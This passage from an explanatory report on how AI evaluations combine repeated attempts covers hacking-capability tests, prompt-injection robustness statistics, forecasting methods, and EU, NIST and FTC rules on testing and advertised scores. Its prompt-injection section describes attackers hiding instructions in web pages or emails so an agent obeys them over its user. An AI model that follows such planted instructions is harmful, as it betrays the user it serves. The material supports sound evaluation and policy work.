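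The real at-least-once scores would be lower for Opus 4.8, because its successes probably cluster in certain starting points. Its 22 successes came from between 5 and 22 of the 50 starting points, so between 10% and 44% of them led to at least one success in five attempts. More attempts might have added few others. An attacker who needs only one working attack wouldn't care that the other starting points led nowhere. All three models could help an attacker here at least some of the time, but readers need the average to see how much the danger has grown.

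Testers have responded to saturation mainly by changing the tests. OpenAI retired two older sets of hacking exercises, and Anthropic stopped running one called Cybench. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* uses a newer set that is still far from saturated. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens on the shorter tasks partly because, without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. The limit helps track progress, but AISI acknowledges that the results understate what an attacker with a bigger budget could do.

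### Hidden instructions and repeated attacks

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. Here the agent is the defender, and its score depends on how many attacks it has to withstand.

In Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt. At least one attack succeeded against 33.6% of targets within 10 attempts, and against 63.0% within 100. A target is one harmful thing that the attacker wants the agent to do. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 later got the lowest result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark.

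OpenAI's main figure for GPT-6 Astra on a Gray Swan test is the share of cases in which at least one of 15 attempted attacks succeeded. This was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A chart also gives results for 1 and 10 attempts. For its internal tests, OpenAI reports only the average per attack. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of those attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23%.

The same model can resist 99.79% of attacks and still fall to 8.5% of determined attackers, partly because an attacker can try many times. If each attack has a 0.21% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 3% in 15 attempts, 19% in 100 and 88% in 1,000. The rest of the difference comes from the attacks, since OpenAI's automated attacker and Gray Swan's contestants use different ones. The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol also depends on the test. It is about eighteenfold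 on OpenAI's and threefold on Gray Swan's.

### Why the rates grow more slowly than the formula predicts

Anthropic found that Opus 4.5's rate rose from 4.7% on one attempt to 63% within 100 attempts. If every target had been equally easy to attack, it would have reached 99%. The independent formula fails here, as it did on office tasks and mathematical conjectures, because successes cluster. Attacks on the easy targets succeed within the first few attempts, so only the hard targets remain for later attempts.

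The published numbers almost exactly match what would happen if attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time against 63% of the targets and never against the other 37%.

| Attempts | Anthropic's figure | If all targets were equally easy | If 37% of targets never fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

This doesn't prove that 37% of the targets are safe. If one attack in 10,000 succeeded against those targets, the figures in the table would hardly change, but an attacker with 10,000 attempts at each would breach most of them. A hundred attempts aren't enough to distinguish a target that can't be breached from one that is breached very rarely, which matters to a defender who faces thousands of attacks.

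When attempts are independent, a mixture of easy and hard targets always has a lower at-least-once score than a uniform set with the same average. If each attempt on a target succeeds with probability p, the chance that the target survives k attempts is (1 − p)^k. This curve bends so that a few very safe targets raise the average survival rate by more than a few very weak ones lower it. If a developer publishes only a single-attempt rate of 4.7%, the score within 100 attempts could therefore be anywhere from 4.7%, if a few targets always fall and the others never do, to 99%, if all targets are equally hard.

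The uncertainty runs in the other direction too. GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% within 15 attempts is compatible with single-attempt rates from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

### Forecasting thousands of attempts from a few

Testing every model thousands of times on every target is impractical, so Kazdan and colleagues, in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), tried to predict at-least-once scores for many attempts from the results of a few. They found that the standard ways of plotting the score against the number of attempts and extending the curve predict poorly when data are scarce. One difficulty is that the points on such a curve all come from the same attempts. They aren't separate pieces of evidence, so a smooth curve through them looks more trustworthy than it is.

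Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how the chances of success vary across targets. They assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. The number of successes on each target then follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution, and the researchers look for the a and b that best explain the counts. The average chance is a / (a + b), and the share of targets that survive k attempts is

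- the product of (b + i) / (a + b + i), for i from 0 to k − 1

For large k, this share shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−a). With a = 0.5 and b = 9.5, the average success rate is 5%, and the predicted at-least-once score is 31% within 10 attempts, 71% within 100 and 90% within 1,000. Once k is large, each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the number of surviving targets to about a third. If all targets had the same 5% chance, practically none would survive 1,000 attempts.

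Kazdan and colleagues also give more attempts to the harder targets. After ten attempts at every target, a tester learns little from an eleventh attempt at one where two have already succeeded, because another will almost certainly succeed within 1,000. A target where none has succeeded could have a 1% or a 0.001% chance of success per attempt, and the forecast depends mostly on such targets.

This uses a limited budget better than equal sampling does, but the forecast still relies on the assumed shape of the curve near zero, where there are few successes to check it against. For Opus 4.5, for example, a beta distribution that matches the rates for 1 and 10 attempts predicts about 85% within 100 attempts, which is closer to the real 63% than the independent formula's 99% but still much too high. The forecast would probably be better with counts for each target, which the method is meant to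 use, than with these two averages. If a tester has seen no successes at all, no method of this kind can narrow the forecast much, because many values of a and b fit the data equally well.

Real attackers may also do better than any forecast that treats attempts as independent, because they learn from their failures. OpenAI tests for this with automated attackers that read the model's answers and adjust over several turns. The model passes at a given number of attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the test gets harder to pass with each attempt OpenAI allows.

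The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attacks times the average success rate, however the successes are spread across targets. A company whose agents face a million attacks a year, with an average success rate of 0.21%, should expect about 2,100 incidents and can plan for them using the single-attempt rate alone. But if a company has one secret to protect from one persistent attacker, it needs to know how well its own agent resists hundreds of attempts, and it can't learn that from an average over other targets or a score for 15 attempts.

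## What regulators and standards bodies ask of safety tests and advertised scores

The European Union asks developers of the most capable AI models to test them hard enough that a danger doesn't go unnoticed. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that advertises an ability without evidence for it. Neither specifies how many attempts to make or how to combine their results, but a developer may have to defend its choices to both.

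### What the EU's Code requires of a test

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet those duties.

Developers who sign the Code must use state-of-the-art elicitation to get the best out of a model, such as adjusting its computing budget, tools and instructions or training it further. Their elicitation must at least match what a realistic misuser could do. A developer that reports only single attempts would struggle to meet this requirement if the misuser could make hundreds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' practice with the Code, lists Anthropic's pass@5 results as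 an example of adapting the computing budget, though the Code does not specify whether five attempts are enough.

To rule out a danger, a tester needs to see far more failures than a misuser will make attempts. The Code gives figures for one kind of attacker, though in its rules on protecting models from theft: about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $168 per run on AISI's hardest network, $1 million buys about 6,000 runs. To show that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding in that many runs, a tester would need about 350,000 runs without a success, costing some $58 million. No developer will do that, so developers have to argue from other evidence, such as how far the failed attempts got. They must also add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, among other things.

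On statistics, the Code requires "high scientific and technical rigour". Developers can demonstrate this by, for example, using large enough samples, testing for statistical significance and repeating runs under different conditions. It also requires that the testing team have enough time and computing power, including for repeat runs, and suggests that 20 business days are appropriate for most tests.

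The Code doesn't fix a number of attempts or a way of combining them, but one clause does set a rule for combining benchmarks. A developer can skip outside evaluation and the public summary if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must not outscore the old one on any relevant benchmark by more than a negligible margin of error. Each extra benchmark therefore makes the exemption harder to get, whereas each extra LAB-Bench task would have made Claude Opus 4 look safer. Taken literally, the rule is very strict. If two models are equally able and chance alone decides which scores higher, the new one will score no higher on all ten of ten benchmarks about once in a thousand comparisons. How strict the rule is in practice depends heavily on what counts as negligible, which the Code doesn't define. The Code also lets developers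 disregard small gains that don't materially raise the risk.

### Voluntary code, binding law

Signing the Code is voluntary. A developer may show in other ways that it meets the Act, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof that it does. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but the Act's duties still bind both companies. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later, with powers to request information, access models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

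Signatories report in much more detail to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, than to the public. The AI Office gets all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with an explanation of how the developer scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities. It also gets at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant evaluation, and can ask for more. Five samples show what the work looks like but are too few to confirm a success rate. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts, five random samples will contain no success 59% of the time.

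The public may get only a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results. A developer could report that its model stayed below a threshold without saying whether it used the average or the best run, how many attempts the model made, or how many versions were tested. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 went well beyond that minimum by giving most of these details.

### NIST on repeated trials

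In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary guidance for testers. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of the guide AI 800-2 in January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. In July, an international network of government institutes was still citing that draft.

The draft treats the number of trials per task as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and notes that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on the best or worst case. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, objects that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. Without them, a tester can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. The researchers used five runs per task,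 which is enough to reveal such patterns across a whole benchmark but too few to measure reliability on any single task precisely, since five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

NIST published a second document, AI 800-3, in February 2026. NIST's *New Report* explains that the document separates two quantities a benchmark score can estimate: benchmark accuracy, which is the model's success rate on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is its success rate on the wider population of similar questions.

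The difference determines how much repeated trials can help. Take n tasks with m attempts at each. Let W be the average of p × (1 − p) over the tasks, which measures how unpredictable the attempts are, and let B be the variance of p between tasks. The standard errors are then

- benchmark accuracy: √(W / (n × m))
- generalized accuracy: √(B / n + W / (n × m))

More attempts reduce only the terms that contain W. The table applies the formulas to Models A and B, the hypothetical pair introduced at the start, each tested on 100 tasks.

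| Standard error, in percentage points | Model A (50% on every task) | Model B (95% on half, 0% on half) |
|---|---|---|
| These tasks, 1 attempt each | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| These tasks, 10 attempts each | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Similar tasks, 1 attempt each | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Similar tasks, 10 attempts each | 1.6 | 4.8 |

Attempting each task ten times makes the forecast for new tasks about three times as precise for Model A but hardly improves it for Model B. Most real agents behave more like Model B, so a developer that wants to predict performance on new tasks needs more tasks rather than more attempts. Two models can also differ clearly on the test questions when there is no clear difference between them on similar questions in general, so an advertiser that ranks them should state which set of questions the ranking covers.

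NIST proposes a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model together. This often narrows the margin of error but requires more assumptions. It also helps show whether variation in results comes from inconsistent answers to the same question or from differences between questions. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about judging logical arguments. On the table task, their answers to any given question were more consistent, but their performance varied more from question to question.

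*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the most direct guidance on scoring rules. It says that pass@k, a majority of N and the mean measure different things, and advises evaluators to pick the one that fits their purpose and document it. It suggests average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. It also advises evaluators to tune prompts and settings on different questions from those they use for the final score. This removes the part of a best-of-many result that is due to luck, as fresh votes do in the Chatbot Arena.

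However, the network's guidance doesn't cover agents in depth, and it leaves out attacks on safeguards and trials of how much a model helps people. NIST began to address those trials in November with a draft, open for comments until 22 February, that it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is short for super intelligence.) The White House finalized a separate voluntary testing framework in August but disclosed neither the document nor the metrics, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the framework sets a number of attempts.

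### Evidence before the advertisement

American advertising law requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim about a product before the advertisement appears. This rule applies to benchmark scores, although they aren't named in it. The FTC established it in a 1972 case about a sunburn treatment made by Pfizer. A company that runs a test only after someone complains has already broken the rule, even if the result supports the claim.

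How much evidence a company needs depends on the claim. If the advertisement mentions a level of proof, as in "tests show", the company must have at least that much. Otherwise the FTC considers the type of product and claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable. A specific claim such as "solves 93% of problems" needs proof, though vague praise such as "our smartest model yet" usually doesn't.

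The FTC applied the rule to an AI accuracy score in its case against Workado, announced in April 2025. Workado sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. It claimed to have developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC's complaint, the underlying model had been trained to work well only on academic writing, and independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

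The FTC objected to the choice of tasks rather than the number of attempts. Suppose the detector was right 98% of the time on academic text and 53% of the time on everything else. For a customer whose texts were one-fifth academic, it would be right 62% of the time. It would reach 90% only if 82% of the customer's texts were academic. An accurate average over the wrong tasks can therefore mislead customers as much as a made-up score.

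Workado agreed to an order that the FTC made final in August 2025. The company may make claims about how well such products work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. It must also keep that evidence, email customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The order binds only Workado, and because the case ended in a settlement, no court reviewed the FTC's reasoning.

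### How the rule might apply to a best-of-n score

The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case over a leading model's benchmark score, so applying the Workado reasoning to such a score is only an analogy. Suppose a developer advertises that its agent "completes 99% of tasks" without disclosing that the agent had four attempts at each task in the test, that one success was enough, and that the average attempt succeeded 70% of the time.

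The developer's evidence supports a claim about four attempts checked automatically. A customer who can work that way may well get 99%, but one who uses the first result will see about 30 failures per hundred tasks instead of one. If ordinary buyers would take the claim to be about one attempt, the developer lacks a reasonable basis for it, much as Workado's 98% didn't support a claim about blog posts.

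The developer would have some good defences. The FTC judges an advertisement by how its intended audience would understand it, and AI engineers may know that a certain benchmark always allows four attempts. The FTC would also have to show that the difference was likely to affect customers' decisions. A disclosure such as xAI's "cons@64" next to Grok 3's score would help, though the FTC has long held that fine print can't correct a misleading headline.

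The FTC considers what experts think is reasonable, so it could cite the International Network's voluntary advice to document how a score combines repeated attempts. A developer that ignored the advice wouldn't automatically break the law, but it would find it harder to argue that nobody in the field expects this documentation.

Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software that summarises patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In a 2024 case, the Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate, and the company settled while denying wrongdoing. If Pieces advertises such metrics or benchmarks, the settlement requires it to explain what they mean and how it calculated them, or to have an independent auditor substantiate the claims. To support the advertised rate at 95% confidence, the company would have had to check about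 300,000 independent outputs, even if it found no severe hallucinations.

Apart from such settlements, a developer can probably advertise an honest single-attempt score without disclosing how widely the results varied, which tasks the model never solves, or how many versions the developer tried before choosing one. Each omission becomes a legal problem only if it makes the advertised claim misleading in a way that matters to buyers.

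### The case against one rule in law

Lawmakers could end disputes over how to score repeated attempts by setting one rule for each kind of claim. For example, an advertised score could be the average of ten attempts, and one success in a hundred attempts could be enough to say a model has a dangerous ability. Scores would then be easier to compare, and developers couldn't choose the rule after seeing the results.

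If a law fixed the number of attempts, that number would soon be wrong. An attacker with $10,000 can make about 118 runs on one of AISI's networks with Claude Opus 4.6, but about 8,400 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A legal limit of one hundred would be roughly right for the first model and far too low for the second. The right number also depends on how much the attacker loses when an attempt fails, which varies by kind of attack. The pass marks in Claude Opus 4's system card stopped being useful within a year, faster than most legislatures could revise a statute.

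Statisticians haven't settled on a method either. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) argues that pass@k gives unstable rankings when there are few trials, and proposes estimating each model's average success rate with an explicit margin of uncertainty. That would improve a ranking, but an average is the wrong measure of the risk from an attacker who needs only one success. NIST writes that there is no "one-size-fits-all formula" for measuring AI performance. Its later draft framework, AI 200-2, gives organisations a method for building their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

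A developer that may choose any suitable rule can choose the most flattering one. The law could limit this without prescribing a particular rule, by requiring developers to record their rule before the test and to publish the number of attempts and successes for each task. The NIST draft already suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual tasks. If developers published results from ten attempts per task, any reader could calculate the average, the at-least-once score and the every-time score for up to ten attempts. For tests of dangerous abilities, these results might show attackers where a model is most useful to them, so developers could give them to the AI Office or another regulator in confidence.
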